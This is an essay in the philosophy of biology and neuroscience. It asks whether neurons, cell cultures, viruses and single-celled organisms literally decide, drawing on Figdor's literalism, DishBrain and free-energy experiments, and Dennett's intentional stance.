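Carrie Figdor rejects the demand that smaller parts be given simpler and simpler abilities. Scientists often ascribe the same activity to a whole and to its parts. A piano string vibrates, for example, and so do its molecules. She also borrows Elliott Sober's example that planets rotate and so do the nuclei of their atoms. This example shows that one verb can apply literally at both scales, although it is a poor example of explanation because the spins of the nuclei contribute practically nothing to the planet's rotation. Figdor argues that saying a part decides would leave an explanation incomplete, not empty, as long as someone could go on to explain how the part does it. This seems right. To avoid a regress, some decisions must be explained without mentioning further decisions, but that explanation could begin below the neuron.

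Figdor's book *Pieces of Mind* (2018) defends a view she calls literalism. Biologists now write in research journals that fruit flies decide, plants choose and neurons predict. Figdor holds that these words refer to the same activities as they do when we use them of people. In *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a blog post about the book, she explains that a literalist need not accept that such statements are true. If "neurons predict" turns out to be false, it will be false in the ordinary way, because neurons don't do what people do when they predict.

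Figdor's main evidence comes from mathematical models. Her example for decisions is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978 for quick choices between two options, such as whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. A running total of evidence starts at zero. At each moment it changes by a small amount that favours the right answer on average, plus some noise. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold, which is a for the right answer and −a for the wrong one. If v is the average rate at which evidence accumulates, and the noise has a strength of 1, then

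probability of choosing correctly = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1.

| | Threshold a | Rate v | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful choice, clear picture | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Hasty choice, clear picture | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| Careful choice, blurred picture | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |

A lower threshold makes the person faster but less accurate, while a blurrier picture makes them slower and less accurate. Because the model links speed to accuracy, measurements can contradict it.

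In 2014, DasGupta and colleagues trained fruit flies to choose the stronger of two samples of an odour, then applied the model to their choices. When the two strengths were closer together, the flies took longer and made more mistakes, as the model predicts. Flies with a mutation in a gene called FoxP took longer to reach similar accuracy.

For neurons, Figdor relies on a model called temporal-difference learning. The learner compares its current prediction of reward with the reward that arrives plus its next prediction, and corrects the current prediction in proportion to the difference. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto based the model on data from animal learning, but in 1981 they suggested that it might also apply to groups of neurons. Two decades later, Suri and Schultz used it to simulate recorded neural activity. Figdor's evidence about neurons therefore mainly supports the claim that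 they predict. Extending the argument to deciding would require showing that a model of choice also fits neurons.

In the blog post *The Evidence*, Figdor compares her reasoning to a traditional argument that other people have minds. In that argument, I know that my mental states cause my behaviour, and I see other people behaving similarly, so the simplest explanation is that they have mental states too. Figdor replaces casual observation with a model of decision-making. Scientists can't choose whether the model will fit the system they choose to try it on, so a good fit is evidence of a shared capacity, regardless of how much the system looks like us.

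### Is traffic a liquid?

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, objects that a model can fit two things that differ in the respect that matters. Engineers use equations from fluid dynamics to predict the flow of traffic, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. She adds that the drift-diffusion model never provided evidence that people make decisions, because psychologists built it on the assumption that they do, so it is unclear why its success with flies should be evidence that flies make decisions.

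Drayson also points to other models of decision-making, in which someone formulates a problem, recalls the available options and picks a rule for choosing among them. Scientists have not successfully applied these models to flies, and she counts this as evidence against saying that flies decide. Figdor regards such models as biased towards humans. Drayson replies that psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model from human behaviour too.

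Drayson's comparison with traffic is persuasive, and the drift-diffusion model provides a closer one. A speck of dust might drift in a slight draught between two walls until it sticks to one of them. If its random movements have the right statistics, both formulas describe it exactly, because they are formulas for diffusion. When the walls are further apart, the speck reaches the downwind wall more reliably but takes longer. It has no evidence and makes no decision. Figdor accepts a similar point about a body of water. She says that if the model fitted the water, this would be some evidence that the water made decisions, but scientists would have good reasons to reject that conclusion.

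Figdor says that a model consists of equations and an interpretation of their symbols. Only the equations fit the speck of dust. For the interpretation to fit as well, the running total must carry information about the options, and reaching the threshold must commit the system to one of them. Researchers can test for both conditions in a fly or a neuron, but they need evidence beyond the fit of the curve.

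García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, accuses Figdor of assuming what she needs to prove. If we accept that flies make decisions, we can use the model to explain how they make them, but not to show that they make them. Figdor responded that her argument relies mainly on scientific practice, and that scientists who extend a model are entitled to assume that their subjects are doing something cognitive. García Rodríguez answered, in *Reply to Figdor* (2020), that he was not criticising the scientists, who can make this assumption because they are asking a different question. But a philosopher who asks whether flies decide can't settle the matter by pointing out that scientists assume they do.

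Edouard Machery, in *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), argues that most of these uses of psychological words extend senses the words already had, some of which may refer only to behaviour. Figdor considers a similar view in *The Technical View, and Summing Up* and asks for a principled reason to apply a behavioural sense to flies but not to people. She says literalism is compatible with behaviourism as long as behaviourism applies to both. In *Why literalism is still the best game in town* (2020), a reply to Drayson, Machery and Eric Schwitzgebel, she concludes that their criticisms leave literalism stronger. Literalism remains tenable as a view about what the word means, but the argument from models needs more support than a good fit.

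### The same argument for free energy

A parallel argument can be made for the free energy principle. If a model that fits two systems is evidence that they share a capacity, and free energy minimisation fits both a person who decides and a neuron, then there is evidence that the neuron decides. This is better than simply claiming that choosing is minimising free energy, because the shared description serves only as evidence. The argument might also seem stronger than Figdor's, since the free energy principle covers far more systems than the drift-diffusion model does.

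The breadth of free energy minimisation makes it weaker evidence that a part decides. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain neuron decides, and that the drift-diffusion model would fit 80 per cent of things that decide and 10 per cent of things that don't. If the model fits the neuron, the probability that the neuron decides rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47 per cent. But if free energy minimisation would fit the neuron whether or not it decided, the probability stays at 10 per cent.

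The argument also fails by Figdor's own standard. She thinks we can confidently say that both planets and nuclei rotate because the equations for rotation help us tell what rotates from what doesn't. The free energy principle offers no such test for deciding. Even if its critics are right that few systems meet its conditions, those conditions concern the statistics of boundaries, so meeting them doesn't show that a system decides.

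Literalism could still be right about the word "decide" even if this argument for applying it to neurons is bad.

### What "the neuron decides" could mean

The sentence has at least four readings, and different facts would make each of them true.

| Reading | Meaning | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | The neuron does what a person does in deciding | It has information about alternatives and settles on one because of how they compare |
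| Weaker sense | The neuron does something simpler of the same general kind | It meets whatever definition the speaker gives |
| Metaphor | It helps to think of the neuron as a decider | Nothing makes it literally true, but it is apt if the comparison is useful |
| Shorthand | The neuron helps to settle what the animal decides | A change in its activity would, in the right circumstances, change the animal's choice |

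Bennett and Hacker would reject the literal reading whatever anyone discovered. García Rodríguez suggests instead that cognitive activities may have no common core, and that each may have only some of an open-ended set of features. A neuron's activity could then be an atypical example of something cognitive, just as a cucumber is literally a fruit but not a typical one. He lists flexible behaviour and a fit with mathematical models among the features neurons have, and conscious feelings and a connection with beliefs and desires among those they lack. This makes the literal reading easier to satisfy, but some features surely matter more than others, since a system that never compared alternatives would be a strange example of a decider, however flexible it was.

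The weaker sense is easy to satisfy, which makes it both attractive and risky. If "decides" means only "fires when its input passes a threshold", many neurons decide, but so do smoke alarms. Speakers need to say which sense they mean, because neuroscientists disagree about what counts as deciding even in people. Brembs (2024) recalls asking John Krakauer whether someone standing still decides which foot to start walking with. Krakauer said no, because "decisions happen for reasons". Figdor objects that a weaker sense treats human abilities as the standard and everything else as a lesser version of them. The objection has less force if we define the weaker sense by exactly what the neuron does, without reference to a human standard.

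The shorthand reading best matches how neuroscientists explicitly define a decision. *Decision-Making and Consciousness* (2021), a chapter in a neuroscience textbook, describes a decision as a provisional commitment, in which considering evidence changes the state of the organism. The commitment belongs to the organism, even if a few neurons make the difference between one commitment and another. In ordinary English, "decide" can mean making the difference in this way, as when a late penalty decides a football match, although the penalty has no preference about who wins. If stimulating a neuron changes an animal's choice, the neuron can be decisive in this sense. To show that the neuron itself decides, an experimenter would also have to find out what it responds to and whether it compares anything.

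## What have experiments on cells and neurons shown?

The experiments that come closest to testing whether neurons decide anything have used many neurons in a dish, rather than single neurons. These neurons are not part of an animal, so any decision can't be attributed to the animal instead. Supporters of the free energy principle designed the best-known of these experiments, so the results also bear on whether the principle predicts anything. Biologists have separately studied viruses and single-celled organisms that seem to choose between options, mostly without mentioning free energy.

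### Neurons that play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected living neurons to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. The researchers grew cortical cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes, up to about a million cells per chip. The ball's height determined which of eight electrodes delivered pulses, and the pulses came faster as the ball got closer. Activity in two other regions of the chip moved the paddle, one up and the other down. After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same rapid burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the ball then set off in a random direction.

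The free energy principle suggested this design. Nobody knows what a dish of neurons would find rewarding, but the principle implies that a system with a boundary will act to make its input less surprising. Kagan and colleagues therefore predicted that the cultures would come to avoid activity that led to unpredictable input, and so would hit the ball more often.

The main comparison covered 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen:

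| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 11 cultures | 138 | yes |
| Mouse neurons | 9 cultures | 101 | yes |
| Medium only | electrical noise in chips without cells | 80 | no |
| Rest | 20 cultures with no information about the game | 42 | no |
| Simulation | random numbers | 38 | no |

The published test statistic for the human cells implies that the average improvement was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the improvements. If the improvements followed a bell curve, the cells got better in roughly four sessions out of five. The sessions came from only 11 cultures, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The human cells also started worse than the chips without cells, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start.

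The cultures never played well. Kagan and colleagues classed any rally of more than three hits as long, and in the later period the human cells did not have significantly more long rallies than the chips without cells. The cultures also seemed to start learning from scratch in each session. Still, average rallies in the later period were longer for both kinds of neurons than for every control group. Greater paddle movement did not explain the difference, since the random-number player moved its paddle the most and didn't improve.

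In a further 486 sessions, Kagan and colleagues varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual pulses after hits and misses, and others received silence instead before the ball restarted. A third group received no feedback, and the ball bounced on after a miss. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved during a session, although those that received silence did better in the later period than those with no feedback. Information about the ball was therefore not enough to produce learning.

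These results don't show that the cultures learned to avoid unpredictability, because the burst after a hit was also faster, shorter and more synchronised than the noise after a miss. Kagan and colleagues suggest that rapid stimulation might stabilise connections between neurons while unpredictable stimulation disrupts them. This would fit Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that fire together. A culture that learned this way could come to repeat whatever firing preceded a hit without predicting its effect.

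To test the link with free energy more directly, Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' activity, a measure of how varied it was, as a stand-in for average surprise. As they had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after unpredictable feedback. But random stimulation would probably make the activity of almost any network more varied. After adjustment for the number of spikes, entropy was even higher after silence than after noise, yet the cultures learned less with silence. Kagan and colleagues respond that the input's unpredictability matters, and that the entropy of the neurons' own activity need not match it. That is reasonable, but it makes the entropy measurements weak evidence for the principle. Kagan and colleagues describe the findings as supportive but not conclusive.

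*Beyond Silicon*, a 2026 survey of computing with physical materials, still presents DishBrain as an example of goal-directed learning. The goal came from the experimenters, who decided which region of the chip would move the paddle up. If they had swapped the two regions, the same firing would have moved the paddle the wrong way. Swapping them halfway through a session would test whether a culture can adjust its activity to keep the input predictable or only repeats activity that an earlier burst strengthened.

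### The argument over "sentience"

Thirty neuroscientists objected to the paper's language in a letter titled *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They defended the widespread negative reaction among scientists and questioned the central claim that a single layer of neurons could show intelligent and sentient behaviour. Tara Spires-Jones had earlier told the Science Media Centre that the results were "super cool" but unsurprising, and described them as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

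Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant the word "sentience" to be deflationary. Their original paper defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They compared this to the technical use of "surprise" in free energy theory. They agreed that misunderstandings should not drive ethical debates, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

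The reply shows that the original claim was more modest than it sounded. A white blood cell that adapts to a steady chemical signal would also count as sentient under the definition, so calling the cultures sentient adds almost nothing to saying that they learned. Showing that the cultures chose between movements would require evidence that they compared what the movements would lead to.

### A simulated player that avoids noise

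The stricter sense of "sentient" that Friston and colleagues later adopted requires a model of the consequences of actions. Their simulated Pong player shows how such a model could produce the short rallies seen in the dish. The player received 30 inputs, each on or off, from the grid on which the ball moved. It had three possible moves and 40 hidden states that followed one another in a fixed loop. Its model did not initially specify which inputs it would receive in each state, or that its moves shifted the paddle.

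Expected free energy counts the random input after a miss as ambiguity. If each of the 30 inputs is equally likely to be on or off, the ambiguity is

30 × ln 2 = 20.8.

Once the player had learned this, it was about a billion (e^20.8) times less likely to make a move that led to pure noise than one that led to a fully predictable state, other things being equal. Until then it played badly, missing every ball for the first 150 steps, a little over half a minute of game time.

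The simulation shows that a player built to predict and compare can produce play like that in the dish just by avoiding noise. It doesn't show that the cultures are built this way, because Friston and colleagues did not fit the model to recordings from them. The simulation also left out the synchronised burst that followed each hit in the real experiment, the feature a Hebbian explanation would rely on. Friston and colleagues take the cultures' failure to play fluently as a sign that the behaviour was "sentient but not intentional", but it could equally be due to coarse input or poor memory.

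They argue that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to repeat rewarded actions, cannot explain the result because nobody knows how to reward a culture. But an experimenter can deliver a reward without knowing that it is one. If a burst of pulses makes the preceding activity more likely to recur, it works as a reward, whatever the experimenter intended. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning programs, but their learning speeds would not show whether the cultures predict the consequences of their activity.

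### Forecasting how a network will learn

A stronger test of the principle came from experiments on separating mixed signals. Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo (2015), in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, found that rat neurons in a dish can learn to do this with electrical pulses, much as a guest at a noisy party can follow one voice among several. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, then asked whether the neurons' responses were consistent with the principle. A later experiment used the principle to predict such responses.

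In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues used a computer to switch two hidden sources on and off at random. Each second, 32 electrodes delivered pulses to the neurons that depended on the sources. Half of the electrodes followed source 1 with a probability of 75 per cent and source 2 otherwise, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers repeated the same 256-step sequence in each of 100 sessions over about 14 hours. By the end, some groups of neurons responded strongly when source 1 was on and weakly when it was off, and others did the same for source 2. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in changing connections between neurons reduced this effect.

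The free energy account treats a group's activity as a belief that its source is on. A calculation with a single electrode shows how neurons could produce such a belief. An electrode that mainly follows source 1 delivers a pulse 87.5 per cent of the time when source 1 is on and 12.5 per cent of the time when it is off. A pulse therefore multiplies the odds that source 1 is on by seven, and the absence of a pulse divides them by seven:

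| Prior probability that the source is on | After a pulse | After no pulse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

When probabilities are written as logarithms, each piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from a total whose starting value is set by the prior. A standard model neuron computes the same sum, with its connection strengths weighting the evidence and its firing threshold acting as the prior. Isomura and colleagues proved that a free energy for this inference has the same form as a cost function for a simple neural network. A rule for changing the connections follows from the same function.

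The table also suggests that a drug that shifts the threshold should reduce the difference between the two responses, as a prior that is too low or too high does. Isomura and colleagues gave some cultures diazepam, which made the neurons less excitable, and others bicuculline, which made them more excitable. Both drugs impaired learning, as priors of 0.2 and 0.8 had in simulations. This supports the model, but one might have expected it without thinking about priors, because neurons that respond to almost everything or almost nothing are bad at telling two sources apart.

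In a more demanding test, Isomura and colleagues estimated the model's thresholds and initial connection strengths from the first 10 sessions, then used the learning rule to predict the other 90 without using recordings from those sessions. Across 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 per cent, and they report predicting more than 80 per cent of the neurons' responses in the last session.

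The 4 per cent figure is a ratio of squares, so the typical error could be as much as a fifth of the typical connection strength. The team also estimated the "observed" strengths by fitting the same kind of model to the recordings, rather than by measuring synapses. Because every session used the same stimuli, a forecast that each culture would keep responding as it did in session 10 might also have done fairly well. The main results compare the free energy forecast with the data, not with a simple benchmark like this.

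Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, repeated the basic experiment in 27 runs with 12 new cultures. The neurons again became selective for the hidden sources, and free energy fell over the sessions because the accuracy of the inferred beliefs rose more than their complexity. These results make it less likely that the earlier finding was peculiar to one laboratory. But the team calculated free energy from recordings throughout the experiment, so they did not test the forecast again.

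*Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, describes the 2023 experiment as the most direct evidence yet that cultured neurons perform this kind of inference. It may well be, but a culture can perform inference without choosing anything. The responses of these cultures had no effect on which pulses came next, so the cultures had no options to compare. The beliefs in the model also belong to the average activity of groups of neurons, so the experiment provides little evidence that any single neuron has a belief.

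### Did free energy predict anything that simpler neuroscience did not?

The learning rule in the forecast combines Hebbian learning with a homeostatic process, which keeps activity from running too high or too low. Neuroscientists knew about both long before the forecast. A computer can make the same forecast from this rule without using the concepts of belief or free energy.

Isomura and colleagues reply that the principle was necessary to balance the two processes correctly. A simple Hebbian rule corresponds to inference with a biased prior and fails to separate the sources. The principle also requires the neurons' activity and the changes in their connections to reduce the same quantity. This constrains the learning rule, which a modeller who knew only how the neurons fired would otherwise have to choose separately. The principle therefore helped to produce a successful forecast, even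 though someone could have reached the same rule another way.

Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so they looked for a prediction that could fail. But a failure would have counted against their network model, not the principle, and the natural response would have been to try a different model. *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025) overstates the case when it calls DishBrain "powerful, tangible evidence that the FEP is a real, physical principle". DishBrain supports the more modest claim that the principle led its users to a form of feedback that worked, which other researchers might not have thought to try.

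A better experiment would vary only the predictability of the feedback. After each miss, one set of cultures could receive a new random pattern of pulses, while another received the same random pattern every time. The patterns would match in rate, strength and duration. On the free energy account, the repeated pattern should become less surprising as the culture learns it, so it should lose its power to discourage misses. If learning depends only on the rate and synchrony of the pulses, both sets should learn to avoid misses equally well.

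### A virus with two strategies

When the virus lambda infects *E. coli*, it usually does one of two things. It may make many copies of itself and burst the cell (lysis), or it may insert its DNA into the cell's chromosome and lie dormant, copied whenever the cell divides (lysogeny). Biologists routinely call this a decision.

*Waddington's Landscapes in the Bacterial World* describes the mechanism as a race between two proteins, CI and Cro, each of which blocks production of the other. If CI gets ahead, it shuts off Cro and the virus becomes dormant, whereas the cell bursts if Cro gets ahead. The outcome depends on conditions in the cell but looks random in any single infection.

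Dormancy becomes more common as the concentration of viruses in a cell rises. That makes sense as a strategy, since several viruses in one cell may be a sign that uninfected cells are getting scarce. But it is not obvious how the switch could respond to the number of viruses, because two viruses carry twice as many copies of every gene as one and so should produce twice as many of the molecules that favour each outcome. Harju, Guessous and colleagues (2026), in *Counting to two*, show that the host's own machinery can make the outcome depend on the number. As a simplified example, suppose each virus makes 100 molecules that favour each outcome, and an enzyme in the host destroys 80 of those that favour dormancy, however many viruses there are. One virus leaves 20 against 100, but two leave 120 against 200. Their model predicts the probability of dormancy from the interactions of molecules,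 in agreement with experiments.

Other biologists describe a vote among the viruses. *Lysis‐lysogeny coexistence* recounts a model in which dormancy occurs only if every virus in the cell "votes" for it. If each virus did so independently with a fixed probability of 0.6, dormancy would occur 60 per cent of the time with one virus but only 36 per cent of the time with two. In fact, dormancy becomes more common with more viruses, so each virus must become more likely to vote for it as the viruses become more concentrated. *To Lyse or Not to Lyse* instead attributes the variation between cells to how far extra copies of the virus's genes increase their output.

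Trinh, Székely and colleagues (2017), in *Cell fate decisions emerge as phages cooperate or compete inside their host*, used four fluorescent colours to follow individual viruses. They found that viruses cooperate on the way to dormancy and compete on the way to lysis, and that a cell sometimes begins both processes. *Lysis‐lysogeny coexistence* reports viral DNA in the chromosomes of some cells that were on course to burst, so these cells had not fully decided, if deciding means settling on one option.

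None of these results shows whether the cell decides or only has a switch. *Natural Biased Coin Encoded in the Genome Determines Cell Strategy* compares the same circuit both to a biased coin and to a rational player in a game, and both comparisons fit the behaviour. CI and Cro also block each other, as two groups of neurons might when a shopper compares cakes. But each group's activity would reflect how good its cake was, whereas the levels of CI and Cro reflect the state of the infection. No known part of the circuit estimates how many descendants either outcome would bring. Natural selection has in effect made that comparison over many generations, by favouring viruses whose switches tended to produce the outcome that left more descendants. Unlike a biased coin, the switch uses information to select an outcome, but it doesn't appear to select one based on how the two compare.

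### Stentor's series of responses

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled organism that can grow to a millimetre long. It anchors itself to underwater surfaces and eats bacteria and other small prey. At the start of the twentieth century, according to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, the physiologist Jacques Loeb explained the behaviour of such organisms as direct reactions to outside forces such as light or gravity. The zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings thought these organisms had simpler versions of the mechanisms that produce behaviour in animals.

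When Jennings repeatedly squirted irritating particles at a *Stentor*, the cell first bent away, then briefly reversed the beating of its cilia (the tiny hairs that draw in food), then contracted, and finally let go of the surface and swam off. Later researchers failed to reproduce this, but they had used a different species. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, went back to the original species, *Stentor roeselii*, and confirmed the order. Individuals varied a great deal, so the order was only a tendency. When a cell either contracted or let go, the choice was consistent with a fair coin toss.

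*Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”* reports that a weak stimulus makes *Paramecium*, another single-celled organism, turn gently, while a stronger one makes it swim backwards first, and for longer when the electrical change across its membrane is larger. Its response is roughly proportional to the stimulus. *Stentor*'s response, however, changes when the same stimulus is repeated, so the cell must keep some record of what has happened. This rules out the simplest version of Loeb's view, in which the present stimulus alone determines the response.

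These responses could still come from a switch with several positions. A substance that built up with each squirt could trigger bending at a low level, contraction at a higher level and detachment at the highest. An alarm clock that rings more loudly each time someone ignores it works similarly. The order is sensible, because bending takes little energy and letting go means giving up a feeding place, but natural selection could have built it in. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* notes that the mechanisms behind such behaviour remain largely unclear.

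An experimenter could test whether the cell compares staying with leaving by changing what it would gain or lose by leaving. If *Stentor* held on for longer when food was plentiful, that would be some evidence of a comparison, although a chemical from the food might simply block detachment. The evidence would be stronger if several unrelated benefits and harms could offset one another, so that plentiful food made up for some irritation and signs of a nearby predator cancelled part of that effect. A fixed sequence of thresholds would not explain this pattern unless something in the cell combined those influences, and the experimenter could then look for that mechanism.

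## Is agency a pattern that only a coarse description shows?

Daniel Dennett held that an agent is anything whose behaviour we can predict well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Suppose biologists one day identify every molecule behind *Stentor*'s responses and can calculate each contraction in advance. Some people would take this as proof that the cell never chose anything, but Dennett would have disagreed, because learning how the mechanism works doesn't make predictions based on beliefs and desires any worse.

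### Three ways to predict the same thing

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

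The intentional stance works well on chess players, who usually have many legal moves but only about half a dozen worth considering. It also works, more modestly, on clams and thermostats. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively is a true believer, and he declined to divide these cases into true believers and things that we merely treat as believers.

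Dennett's intentional stance seems to apply to everything, but he argued that it gains us nothing when applied to the lectern in his lecture room. One could describe the lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. But everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit.

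### What would the Martians miss?

Perhaps we use the intentional stance just because the physics is too hard for us, in which case agency might reflect only our limits. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who can predict people particle by particle, as an engineer predicts a thermostat.

Dennett replied with the example of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares. The Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have dialled and spoken differently, or another broker could have placed the order, and the market would have responded in the same way. The Martians could calculate each case separately and get every answer right, but they would miss a real pattern unless they saw what the cases had in common. Dennett concluded that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how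 well it works is an objective fact.

The reply shows that coarse patterns are real even for someone who doesn't need them, but not that the patterns involve belief. Dennett himself compares the broker's order to a spark plug, since many different devices would do the same job in the same socket, and nobody thinks spark plugs have beliefs. In *E. coli*, many different arrangements of molecules amount to "more phosphate on CheY", and all of them make a tumble more likely. The design stance is enough to pick out that pattern.

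### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a point-by-point list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His example was a set of printed frames of 900 dots, each showing five black bars, with different amounts of noise. Listing the colour of every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. For a fairly clean frame, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits.

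If a fraction e of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes about

900 × [−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)] bits.

This comes to 73 bits when 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, 730 when 25 per cent are, and the full 900 when half are, at which point no trace of the bars is left. Giving each frame a short name doesn't get around this, because a general code would need a name for every possible frame, and the names would be as long as the list.

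The criterion is about reproducing one set of data exactly. The Bactra Review's review of *Brainchildren* points out that producing data of the same kind is easier, because randomness then has a short description. Coin tossing, for example, can be modelled by tossing a coin. A bacterium tumbles at partly random moments, so a biologist may want only a short rule that gets the odds of a tumble right.

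Dennett's most useful example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off. This rule is the entire physics of the grid, and it leaves nothing hidden or uncertain. Yet a pattern of about ten trillion cells could work as a computer and play chess. To predict its next move, someone could apply the rule to all those cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or ask what a good player would do. The second method still works for someone who knows the mechanism completely.

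### How long does the agent model stay ahead?

Imagine a creature that moves one square north, south, east or west at each turn. A random-walk model gives each observed move a probability of 0.25. An agent model, which says that the creature is heading for some food, gives each observed move a probability of 0.9. After ten moves, the evidence favours the agent model by

(0.9 / 0.25)¹⁰ ≈ 366,000 to 1.

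Now add a full mechanical model that gives each move a probability of 1 but takes 1,000 more bits to state than the agent model. Recording a move costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. That is 2 bits for the random walk, 0.152 for the agent model and nothing for the mechanical model. The mechanical model therefore gains 0.152 bits a move and makes up its 1,000 bits after about 6,600 moves. The table shows the total description length in bits, assuming that the agent model takes 10 bits more to state than the random walk:

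| Moves | Random walk | Agent | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 162 | 1,010 |
| 6,600 | 13,200 | 1,013 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 1,530 | 1,010 |

Whether something is an agent shouldn't depend on how long anyone has watched it, but it would if being an agent meant that the agent model gave the shortest description. The creature would then stop being an agent after about 6,600 moves, even though nothing about it had changed. If the same mechanical model covered a thousand such creatures, an observer who pooled their records would reach that point after seven moves from each creature.

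Dennett's criterion avoids this result because the agent model only has to outperform the move-by-move list, and its advantage over that list keeps growing however well the mechanical model does. Dennett accepts that physical predictions are more accurate than intentional ones, but says they usually require far too much calculation. So on his view, a fully understood mechanism can still be an agent.

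The crossover at 6,600 moves also depends on the agent model never learning. Its predictions have all been right so far, so a sensible observer would raise the 0.9. A model that starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, and learns from the record, needs only log₂(n + 1) bits for n faultless moves, or about 13 bits for 6,600. The mechanical model would then need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ moves to catch up. But if the creature strays one time in ten, the agent model needs about 0.63 bits a move, and the mechanical model overtakes it after about 1,600 moves. The mechanical model's long-run advantage comes entirely from predicting the creature's lapses. Similarly, knowing about someone's neurons adds little to a forecast of what they will do when they reliably get what they want, and adds more when they are less reliable, for example when they are drunk.

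Millhouse (2021) proposes a different criterion, based on the length of the program needed to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. A fairly short program could read the chess position off the Game of Life grid, but a program that matched a rock's vibrations to a game of chess would have to contain the game. The program's length doesn't depend on how many moves anyone has seen, so this criterion is better suited to a claim about the system itself.

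### Testing for agents with Bayes' rule

Almost any lasting regularity can be described more briefly than by a complete list of the data, so Dennett's criterion can't by itself distinguish agents from other patterns. To do that, we have to compare the agent model with another coarse model. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares agents with devices. It describes a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by a goal that it usually does its best to achieve. The test starts with even odds between the two, averages over many possible devices and goals, and updates on the observed behaviour by Bayes' rule.

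The test used a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the square ahead and their own last move, while the agents tried to reach a balloon.

| Behaviour | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
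| Moves at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The triangle that took a detour looked more like an agent than the one that went straight, because its balloon was hard to reach and a simple reaction rule was unlikely to get there. Another triangle set off for one balloon and then went to a different one. The test classed it as an agent only if the agent model allowed for changes of goal; otherwise the device model did better. The classification therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer has thought of. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids.

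A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally short. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contained a network that could play well without searching through possible continuations. The network's mechanical description is a long list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is brief, so Orseau and colleagues count it as strongly inviting the intentional stance. Such a test can't settle whether something decides, because it detects behaviour that fits a goal but can't show that comparing options produced that behaviour.

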